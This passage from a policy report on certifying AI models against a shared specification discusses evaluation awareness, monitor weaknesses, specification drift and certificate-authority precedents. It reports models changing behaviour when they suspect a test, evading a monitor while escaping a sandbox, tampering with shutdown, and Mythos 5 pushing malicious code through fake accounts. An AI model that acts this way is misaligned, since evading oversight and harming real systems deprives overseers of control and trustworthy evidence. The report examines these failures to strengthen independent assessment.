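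Replacing the tasks makes it harder to compare developers, because the spring set may be easier than the autumn one. Assessing all developers on the same set in the same week would be fairest, but their release dates differ. The scheme's operator could instead run every new set on a frozen reference model. If the reference model overran in 3 per cent of runs on the old set and 4 per cent on the new one, the new set is harder. The operator can then replace some tasks before using the new set to certify any developer.

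### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. To measure this, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which was which (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

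In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding from its user that it had broken a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned being tested more often, and further experiments showed that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

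By May 2026, models that recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour were threatening the validity of some alignment audits, according to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) based partly on interviews with 25 experts.

In December, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of pre-release test runs, the highest figure published so far. The figure is taken from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that the evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), so the problem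 would affect any leading developer's certificate.

Anthropic's constitution asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested, and a model could suspect a test in every run and still do that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a figure closer to what an assessor needs, taken from Anthropic's own documentation for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

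cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Without that, an assessor can only work out how much a clean result might be worth in the worst case. Suppose a model completes the 3,000 runs of the shutdown test without tampering, which at best puts its tampering rate below about 0.1 per cent. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of the runs, however, only 120 of them show what it does when it suspects nothing, and a clean record in 120 runs puts that rate only below 2.5 per cent.

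Evaluation awareness can also reverse a comparison between rivals. In this illustration, neither model ever overruns when it suspects a test.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overruns when the model suspects nothing | 5% | 2% |
| Share of test runs in which it suspects a test | 96% | 40% |
| Overruns measured in the test | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Developer A passes a 1 per cent limit and developer B fails, even though A's customers may see more than twice as many overruns as B's. The scheme should therefore require assessors to estimate how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, not just how often it occurs. An experiment that changes the awareness while keeping the task fixed does this better than comparing the runs in which a model voiced suspicion with the rest, because a strange task may both arouse suspicion and provoke misbehaviour. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed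 Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some of these experiments.

A model's belief that it is in a test shouldn't excuse a failure. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skill, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then studied the model in simulated copies of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as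 important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The cause may be improved training or the models' awareness that they are being evaluated. Both explanations predict the same low failure rate in a test, so more tests of the same kind can't settle the question.

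### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026 METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic's August claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. That claim is broader than any in the draft shutdown requirement. Anthropic's previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary.

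Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this conclusion on several separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that they are very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without Anthropic knowing, and that safeguards would probably mitigate much of the remaining harm. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

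METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

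They would not give the same credit to alignment training or safeguards. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A little probability shows why a method's ability to detect trouble matters so much. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that 95 per cent of sound models get a clean result. If faulty models usually recognise the tests and 80 per cent of them also get a clean result, then a clean result lowers the suspicion only to

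(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6 per cent.

If only 10 per cent of faulty models passed the tests, a clean result would lower the estimated probability that a model was faulty to 1.2 per cent. METR could accept that the tests had found little without concluding much from that.

METR (2026) had raised the same problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

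While a model's capability is limited, there is good reason to be confident that it won't cause a catastrophe, but this doesn't show that it follows a specification. The same model may ignore stop instructions every day. A developer should therefore not be able to present a verdict like METR's as evidence of conformity. The review is still a good example of how to report a verdict, because it separates the conclusion from the arguments for it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a single pass or fail would have hidden.

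METR's access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff the kind of inside access that its chief executive had proposed in September, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. But better access doesn't always let competitors see more of the evidence. In another high-access project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done this, but a rival has to trust METR's judgement about the redacted evidence.

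### Evidence from outside the test

Road tests exposed Volkswagen because the cars were in ordinary use, and monitoring a model in real use has the same advantage. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. The volume of use makes even a mediocre monitor valuable. If a service handles a million stop instructions, and a monitor that catches half of all tampering finds none, the tampering rate is below about

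3 / (1,000,000 × 0.5) = 6 in a million.

But this assumes that the monitor misses cases at random. If it never detects one kind of tampering, even a million clean records are no evidence that this kind didn't occur.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening. In one experiment, the institute asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models, as 凤凰网 reports. The model refused in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. The test measured what a pre-release version without safeguards could do when asked, not how often it would try unprompted. The monitor caught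 nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and UK AISI still considers monitoring useful. To certify a developer, assessors should test its monitor with planted failures and report how many it caught.

Incident records cover some of what monitors miss, but only if someone searches them thoroughly. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had entered real companies' systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth case while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Sometimes outsiders are the first to find an incident. O'Keefe and Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) reports that independent researchers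 discovered an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems months after it happened.

Incident counts are therefore minimums, and a developer that searches carefully will look worse than one that doesn't. So an assessor shouldn't rank developers by how many incidents they disclose. It can instead check how each developer searched, how quickly it reported what it found, and whether it left out anything the assessor already knew about.

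Training records can show why a clean test result deserves less weight. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed in its August report, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and exposing the models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. If training has rewarded reasoning for looking good, such reasoning is weaker evidence of good intentions. An assessor who saw only the finished model might never learn of such lapses. Even with the records, a search for test tasks may miss reworded ones.

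An assessor can learn some facts only from insiders. Measurements showed that Volkswagen's cars polluted more on the road than in tests, but an employee explained why, and only after the software had been on American roads for six years. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, but somebody who knows that a company trained its model to pass the shutdown test might not be protected. Developers that join a shared scheme should promise in writing not to retaliate against staff who contact the assessor or the scheme's operator, though even then a lack of reports would be very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

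Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might one day show directly whether a model treats tests differently. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote on 3 December 2026 that the company now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In May, Taylor and colleagues had reached a similar view of the more advanced methods. Developers also have different tools, mostly private, so an assessor could inspect one company's model more closely than another's. For now, a suspicious readout is a good reason to test further, but a developer shouldn't get credit for a clean one.

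### What an assessor can certify

| Claim | Should the assessor certify it? | Evidence to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| This snapshot overran in 0.6 per cent of runs in this test | Yes | Whether the tasks were new; how often the model showed awareness of a test |
| It does as well on unseen tasks as on published ones | Yes | Both failure rates, and a check that the two sets are equally hard |
| Monitoring found no tampering in the past six months | Yes, for that period | Number of tasks monitored; share of planted failures the monitor caught |
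| Awareness of a test changes its overrun rate by less than half a percentage point | Only after an experiment that varies awareness | The method, the margin of error and the tasks used |
| The developer did not train on test tasks | Only as "none found in the records examined" | Which records, and how the assessor searched them |
| It behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching | No | |
| It is aligned, or has no hidden goals | No | |

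The assessor should decline the last two because nobody has an accepted way to check them. Cotra (2026) makes a similar point about loss of control in general in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught them to game the benchmarks. An assessor can still publish an opinion on such questions, as METR did, provided nobody can mistake it for a certificate.

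Behavioural tests are fairly good evidence about overruns caused by incompetence, because a model that misreads instructions or loses track of a long task will probably do so in a test as well, even if it recognises the test. They are much weaker evidence about tampering, because a model that recognised the test could refrain from tampering during it. An assessor can certify that a model did not tamper during the shutdown test, but should not let the developer present this as a finding that the model does not tamper in general.

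## Keeping a certificate valid as the specification and the models change

Under the draft shutdown clause, an agent fails if it moves its last 12 files after its operator tells it to stop. Suppose an assessor certifies an agent that doesn't do this. During the following year, the specification's owner might amend the clause to let agents finish their current batch. Even if the text stays the same, assessors might gradually stop counting a finished batch as an overrun, or one developer's assessor might keep counting it after a rival's assessor has stopped. The developer might also retrain the agent, so that customers no longer use the snapshot named on the certificate.

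*Specification drift* occurs when the specification's text is amended or its interpretation changes over time, so that old and new certificates no longer mean the same thing. If assessors interpret the specification differently from one another, even certificates issued on the same day mean different things. Updating a model doesn't change what its certificate means, but it may make the certificate false.

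### How developers have revised their own documents

OpenAI's release notes list five revisions of its Model Spec between September 2025 and October 2026, or about one every 15 weeks. Independent advice on writing such documents is more recent. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues published *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* in November 2026, noting that little such advice existed.

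| Revision of the Model Spec | Main changes | What a certificate against the previous text would still show |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | The top authority level, renamed Root, moved above System; new principles for agents | Conduct in ordinary chats, but little about agents |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance; some tool outputs may carry authority | Conduct on other subjects, but not how the model should treat tool outputs |
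| 18 December 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Conduct towards adults |
| 18 August 2026 | More on teenagers and false premises; a new section on admitting limits | Most of what it showed before |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganised around five values; most style rules removed; control of side effects moved from root to user level | Conduct under the rules that kept their wording and level |

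The October 2026 revision was the largest. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But the change to the rule on side effects could reverse a verdict. Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a database and says it needn't mention anything it permanently deletes. An agent that obeyed could have failed under the old version, where the rule was root-level and users couldn't override it, but could pass under the new one. Mowshowitz relays Claude Opus's opinion that the change makes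 no practical difference, given what users could already permit. An assessor could test this by grading stored logs against both versions.

The revision also added a root-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test. No earlier certificate would cover this rule. That gap matters because Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real targets while reasoning that they were simulated.

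According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Anthropic replaced its May 2023 constitution partly because Claude struggled to apply the guidelines to new situations. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that the January 2026 version relies more on principles than on rigid rules, though it keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. A certificate against the 2023 text would now mean little except where a hard constraint repeats an old rule. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, notes that the 84-page document applies to Claude's mainline, general-purpose models, so a certificate would also have to state whether the document covers a specialised model.

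Safety frameworks, in which developers say how they will handle dangerous capabilities, have changed as well. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. A certificate that said only that Anthropic "complies with its Responsible Scaling Policy" could have stayed true throughout, even though the policy now committed the company to much less. This is the simplest reason to number the versions and print the number on the certificate.

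Amendments also need transition periods. New assessments could use the new text from its effective date, while certificates issued against the old text remain valid for another six months. This works badly if amendments come too often. If the Model Spec had been the shared text, certificates against four versions would have been valid at once in January 2026. The owner should therefore amend the specification on two fixed dates a year, with an emergency procedure for dangerous mistakes. If an amendment affects three clauses, assessors can retest only those three and keep the other verdicts.

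### When the reading changes but the text does not

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under OpenAI's own framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also act on their own for long periods. Two outside critics found the wording clear.

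xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Each company decided what its rule meant when it already had a model to release, though both may have been sincere. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes beforehand.

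Assessors' interpretation of the specification can also drift without anyone announcing a change. A scheme could detect this by having assessors grade the same 200 sealed logs every year. Suppose they fail 40 logs one year and 28 the next, with 14 logs changing from fail to pass and two from pass to fail. This would indicate that the assessors had become more lenient, because random changes would go both ways about equally often and would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

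The remedy for an unclear clause is a binding interpretation, meaning a published ruling on what the clause requires. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, keeps all its rulings in CCMB's 263-page *CC Errata and Interpretation*, which pairs each reported problem with a correction or an interpretation. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law and explicit rulings to deal with messy cases, but OpenAI makes the rulings on its own text. For a shared specification, a panel that includes no developers' employees should make the rulings, and each ruling should bind every assessor from the same date. Otherwise one assessor may hear privately that saving a log file after a stop instruction is harmless, while another continues to fail models for it.

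### Minor and major changes in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria scheme also has a procedure for products that change after certification. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the scheme's development board, describes this procedure, which is also called *assurance continuity*. The developer tests its changes and writes an impact analysis report listing each change and the earlier evidence it affects. The authority that issued the certificate then decides whether the changes are minor or major.

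If the changes are minor, the authority adds the new version to the certificate's public listing and publishes a short report. It can generally keep adding versions for two years after certification. For major changes, an independent evaluator re-examines the product, reusing any earlier results that still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, follows a February 2024 edition of the procedure and offers the same two routes.

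Whether a change is minor or major depends on how it affects the evidence, not on its size. A new product name is minor, a new security requirement is major, and a bug fix may be either. In March 2025 the American scheme, CCEVS, approved a patch-level update to CertAgent, which issues digital certificates, as maintenance.

Several minor changes can add up to a major one. The Japanese scheme, run by IPA, therefore tells developers to compare each update with the version originally certified as well as with the previous one. The same rule would be valuable for AI. Suppose a certified model overruns in 0.5 per cent of runs, and each of five updates adds 0.2 percentage points. The fifth update then overruns in 1.5 per cent of runs, well above the limit. An assessor would need about 23,000 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase from the first update, but only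 about 1,550 runs of each to have the same chance of detecting the difference between the original and the fifth update.

The Common Criteria also cover products that stay the same while attack methods improve. The certificate holder can ask for a re-assessment, which repeats the search for weaknesses with current methods. If the product does worse than before and the holder won't publish the result, the certificate stops being valid. A scheme for AI should copy this rule, but its operator should also be able to order a re-assessment, for example when somebody publishes a new jailbreak, because a developer that fears the result could otherwise avoid re-assessment by never asking for it.

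Even a certificate for an unchanged product should expire. Common Criteria certificates once lasted indefinitely, but since June 2019 the scheme has limited them, usually to five years. According to CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021), certificates "can only be considered technically valid at their time of issuance", so the five-year limit is an administrative convenience. Approving a minor change does not extend the period, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

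The procedure is partly unsuited to AI because training can alter billions of weights at once, whereas engineers who patch an ordinary program can usually say which parts they changed. Nobody can show by analysis that training a model to give shorter answers did not change how it responds to stop instructions. Any change to the weights should therefore count as major until a retest shows otherwise. The Common Criteria also assume that the authority has an appropriate level of trust in the developer. The developer's rivals do not have that trust, so an assessor should run the retest.

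The table shows how a scheme might treat different changes.

| What changed | What the certificate needs |
|---|---|
| Product name or documentation | A note in the public register |
| System prompt, filters, thinking time or numerical precision | A standard retest within a few days |
| Further training | A standard retest with some new tasks, before release |
| A new base model, or tools that let the model do much more | A full assessment |
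| Nothing in the product, but a new attack or a serious incident | A re-assessment of the clauses affected |

Changes to settings belong on the list because they can happen by accident. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking level of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, and restored it on 4 February. A certificate naming that model and setting would have been wrong for 25 days.

One name can also cover different products. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, records that OpenAI updated GPT-6 for its free and cheapest plans on 29 October. The main GPT-6 model on two more expensive plans did not change, so the claim "GPT-6 conforms" would have been ambiguous that day.

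### Certifying a developer that releases every few weeks

Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis noted that month in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Four releases have three gaps between them, so a new model appeared about every 2.3 weeks. An assessment that began on the day of a release and took 12 weeks would therefore end

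12 / 2.3 ≈ 5

releases late.

A certificate might still be useful after a newer model is released, because the new model does not always replace the old one. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reached ChatGPT on 9 July, and OpenAI plans to retire it there on 23 December, about 24 weeks later. A 12-week assessment started at release would have left the model certified for half of that period.

Issuing one certificate for all models built on the same base could save time, but it would be too broad, because much of a model's conduct comes from later training. European guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. That grouping makes sense for a duty to keep assessing risk, but not for certifying conduct. A shared product name is no better a reason to certify models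 together. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5 misbehaved more than ten times as often as Mythos 5.2, so a buyer would have learned very little from one certificate covering both.

Another possibility is to certify the developer's *process* for testing releases and then let it test each model itself. This is the fastest option, but it has the weakness of any first-party assessment. Poly Implant Prothèse had an approved quality system while it sold breast implants filled with unapproved silicone. Spot checks would help. If a developer releases 20 models a year and three fail the specification, an assessor who retests five at random has a 60 per cent chance of examining at least one of the three.

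The third option is to extend a snapshot's certificate to *defined changes*, provided each new version passes a standard retest. The retest could take days instead of weeks because the assessor already has the access, harness and judges. The difficulty is deciding which changes need more than a retest.

Google's Deep Think update of February 2026 shows how a developer might avoid the rule. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.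 The trigger for a full assessment should therefore be something an outsider can observe, such as a jump of a stated size on a named benchmark.

The best arrangement is probably to certify the process once a year, retest every release, and fully assess the leading model every six months. METR's example framework also includes a full risk assessment every six months, but it makes an exception if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. A developer that released a better model every few weeks could use that exception indefinitely, so a conduct scheme should leave it out, even though the developer would still have to assess each new model before release. The register should list a new version as unassessed until it passes its retest.

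### How browser makers police certificate authorities

The closest precedent is the system that lets a browser trust a website. When somebody visits a bank's site, the bank's server presents a digital certificate in which a company called a *certificate authority* confirms that the server belongs to that address. Dozens of authorities compete to sell these certificates. Almost any of them can issue one for any website, so a careless authority endangers the customers of all the others. A browser accepts a certificate only if the browser's maker has listed the authority as trusted.

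The authorities all work under the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), version 2.2.6 of which dates from 31 March 2026. The forum's members amend it by ballot, which requires two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers. Amendments can take effect in stages. Under a ballot passed in April 2025, the maximum life of a website's certificate falls from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, to 100 in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029. Each authority chooses and pays an outside auditor, who examines it every year.

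These audits did not prevent some serious failures. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had passed its audits, but investigators found weak passwords, outdated software and no antivirus protection on its servers. The company noticed the break-in in July and did not tell the public. In late August, Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities Google used, rejected the certificate, and an Iranian user reported the problem. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt in September. The forum adopted the first Baseline Requirements that November.

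Symantec was much larger. In January 2017 an outside researcher searched public logs, in which authorities record the certificates they issue, and found some that Symantec should not have issued. Google first investigated 127 certificates but eventually questioned at least 30,000, because Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates without proper supervision. Symantec called this exaggerated. Browser makers could not reject all of Symantec's certificates at once because there were too many, so they phased them out during 2018. Symantec sold the business to a competitor.

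A 2023 amendment to the Baseline Requirements discouraged certificate authorities from including a certain link in certificates, but a separate guideline still required the link in a premium type. Entrust misread the amendment and left the link out of premium certificates too, about 26,000 of them. The mistake endangered nobody, but the rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days. Instead, it kept issuing them and asked to leave the existing ones in place. Entrust had also promised to improve after earlier lapses. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, while existing ones would work until they expired. Mozilla and Apple also withdrew their trust.

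The auditors reviewed procedures and samples once a year, whereas a browser's own check exposed DigiNotar and a public log exposed Symantec. For AI models, test purchases and a public register of failure rates and incidents could expose problems in a similar way. The register would be less complete than the certificate logs, because nobody can log every answer a model gives.

Neither the auditors nor the forum removed any authority. The Baseline Requirements are, by their own terms, necessary but not sufficient, so an authority that meets them is not entitled to a place in a browser. The policy of the CCADB, a database that browser makers share, also lets each maker set stricter rules.

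Browser makers have imposed rules that certificate authorities opposed. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificates' validity to 398 days, although every browser maker that voted supported it. A few months later Apple announced that its devices would reject certificates valid for longer than that, and the authorities had to comply. Browser makers are not perfectly neutral, since Google also runs a certificate authority, but they have a reason to be strict because trusting careless authorities puts their own users at risk.

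### Suspension, withdrawal and appeal

*Suspension* restricts a certificate temporarily, while *withdrawal* cancels it. A scheme should suspend a certificate quickly when customers may be at risk and the facts are unclear, for example if a developer can't explain why its service no longer matches the certified snapshot. It should withdraw the certificate if an investigation confirms the problem and the developer misses a deadline for fixing it. Serious deception, such as swapping the model after the test, should lead straight to withdrawal. The scheme can limit either decision to the affected clauses.

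The scheme also has to tell people when it suspends a certificate. A hospital that downloaded a certificate in spring won't know that the scheme suspended it in summer, so the public register has to show the current status. The register may not be enough, because users have to check it. Web browsers have never reliably checked whether a website's certificate has been revoked, because the check is slow and often fails. This was one reason for the decision to cut the maximum lifetime of those certificates to 47 days. An expiry date works without anyone having to act. Certificates for AI models could last 90 days and renew automatically as long as the model passes its retests.

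A developer should be able to appeal a suspension to people with no stake in any developer, who would decide within 30 days. A suspension over a safety clause should stay in force during the appeal, or developers will appeal just to keep selling. This will sometimes be unfair to an innocent developer, so the deadline should be short. Competitors should be able to appeal a decision to leave a certificate in place if they supply logs that an assessor can reproduce.

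If a certificate turns out to be false because a developer swapped its model or hid an incident, the developer should compensate its customers. The simplest way to arrange this is a clause in each sales contract that lets the customer leave without penalty and recover its losses. Assessors should be liable for negligence, as French courts decided in the case of the company that certified PIP breast implants, but not for missing a rare failure in a competent test.

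Fines may matter less than contracts, because the maximum under California's law on advanced AI is $1 million per violation. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, and Gallagher notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching that annual rate in early 2026.

It is much harder to say who could impose any of this on a leading AI developer. The scheme's operator could withdraw the certificate and sue over misuse of its mark, but this would only hurt the developer if buyers care about the certificate. The White House Joint Commitment has no announced penalties, and the FRONTIER Act, which would create a power to suspend models, is not yet law.

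Cloud platforms and app stores are the nearest equivalent of browser makers, since they could refuse to carry uncertified models or display a warning. But Google and Microsoft own such platforms and also develop models, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. If a platform dropped a rival's model, people might suspect it of doing so for commercial reasons. The leading developers also sell directly to customers.

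Large buyers are a better prospect. Governments, hospital groups and insurers could promise in advance to stop buying or covering a model if it loses its certificate. Changing suppliers would take them longer than the afternoon a website needs to replace its certificate, because a hospital, for example, may have built its record-keeping around one model. They could refuse new contracts at once and let existing ones run out, as Chrome did with Entrust's certificates. Unless enough buyers make that promise, nobody could sanction a leading AI developer as the browser makers sanctioned Entrust.

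### Keeping rivals from weakening the specification together

Developers could also keep their certificates by lowering the requirements. OpenAI says that when training produces behaviour inconsistent with its Model Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. That is reasonable for a company's own document, because the text is sometimes wrong. With a shared specification, though, developers that all failed a clause could agree that the clause was wrong.

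Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how such pressure builds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher concludes that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone.

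A shared specification would largely solve that problem, since a developer that kept to it would no longer lose ground to rivals that had promised less. But it would also make weakening the rules less embarrassing, because a company that weakens its rules alone looks bad beside its competitors, and it wouldn't if they all weakened theirs at the same time.

Developers won't always want the same changes. One that meets a clause more cheaply than its rivals has a reason to keep it. But clauses that most developers find expensive are the most likely to be weakened. If four of six developers want to loosen one, they already have two-thirds of the votes. Amendments should therefore also need a majority among buyers, insurers and public-interest groups, who would have the role that browser makers have in the CA/Browser Forum.

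Gallagher prefers the model of American accounting standards, which an independent non-profit writes under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. This model would be safer for setting thresholds such as the 1 per cent limit on overruns, where developers' self-interest is most obvious. Developers could still advise on what is technically possible.

Loosening a clause should require a larger majority and longer notice than tightening it. People will disagree about whether an amendment loosens or tightens a clause, as they might about OpenAI's change to side effects, but assessors can test this by grading stored logs under both texts. Suppose 60 of 1,000 logs failed under the old text and 45 fail under the new one, because 20 that failed now pass and five that passed now fail. The amendment mostly loosens the clause, and anyone can read the 20 logs to see what it would now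 allow. For a year after any amendment, assessors should also run the old test and publish both failure rates, so that no developer can present a lower standard as an improvement in its model.

A scheme should allow some amendments that loosen the specification. In the SpecEval study, judges applying OpenAI's specification failed models for explaining how to perform CPR. If a clause leads to verdicts like that, the scheme should be able to correct it within days. Buyers who think an amendment goes too far can still demand certificates against the old version, as long as the scheme lets assessors issue them.

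## Getting a certificate recognised in other countries

A developer that sells its model in 50 countries wants to avoid 50 assessments, while its rivals want to stop it from getting a certificate in the most lenient country and using it everywhere else. Any arrangement for accepting foreign assessments has to deal with both problems, and how well it does so depends largely on what exactly a country accepts.

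A developer that advertises a certificate "recognised in 30 countries" could mean any of four things. Suppose an American assessor runs the shutdown test on an agent, counts 18 overruns in 3,000 runs and issues a certificate. A foreign authority could accept the *test data* and apply its own limit. Under the strict decision rule described earlier, a limit of 1 per cent allows up to 20 overruns and a limit of 0.5 per cent allows only eight, so the agent would pass in a country with the first limit and fail in a country with the second. The authority could accept the *assessor's competence* and trust that assessor to test other models, perhaps against the authority's own rules. It could accept the *certificate*, and with it the conclusion that the agent meets the requirement. Or it could give the certificate *legal effect*, so that holding one satisfies a duty in that country's law.

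### The worldwide accreditation arrangement

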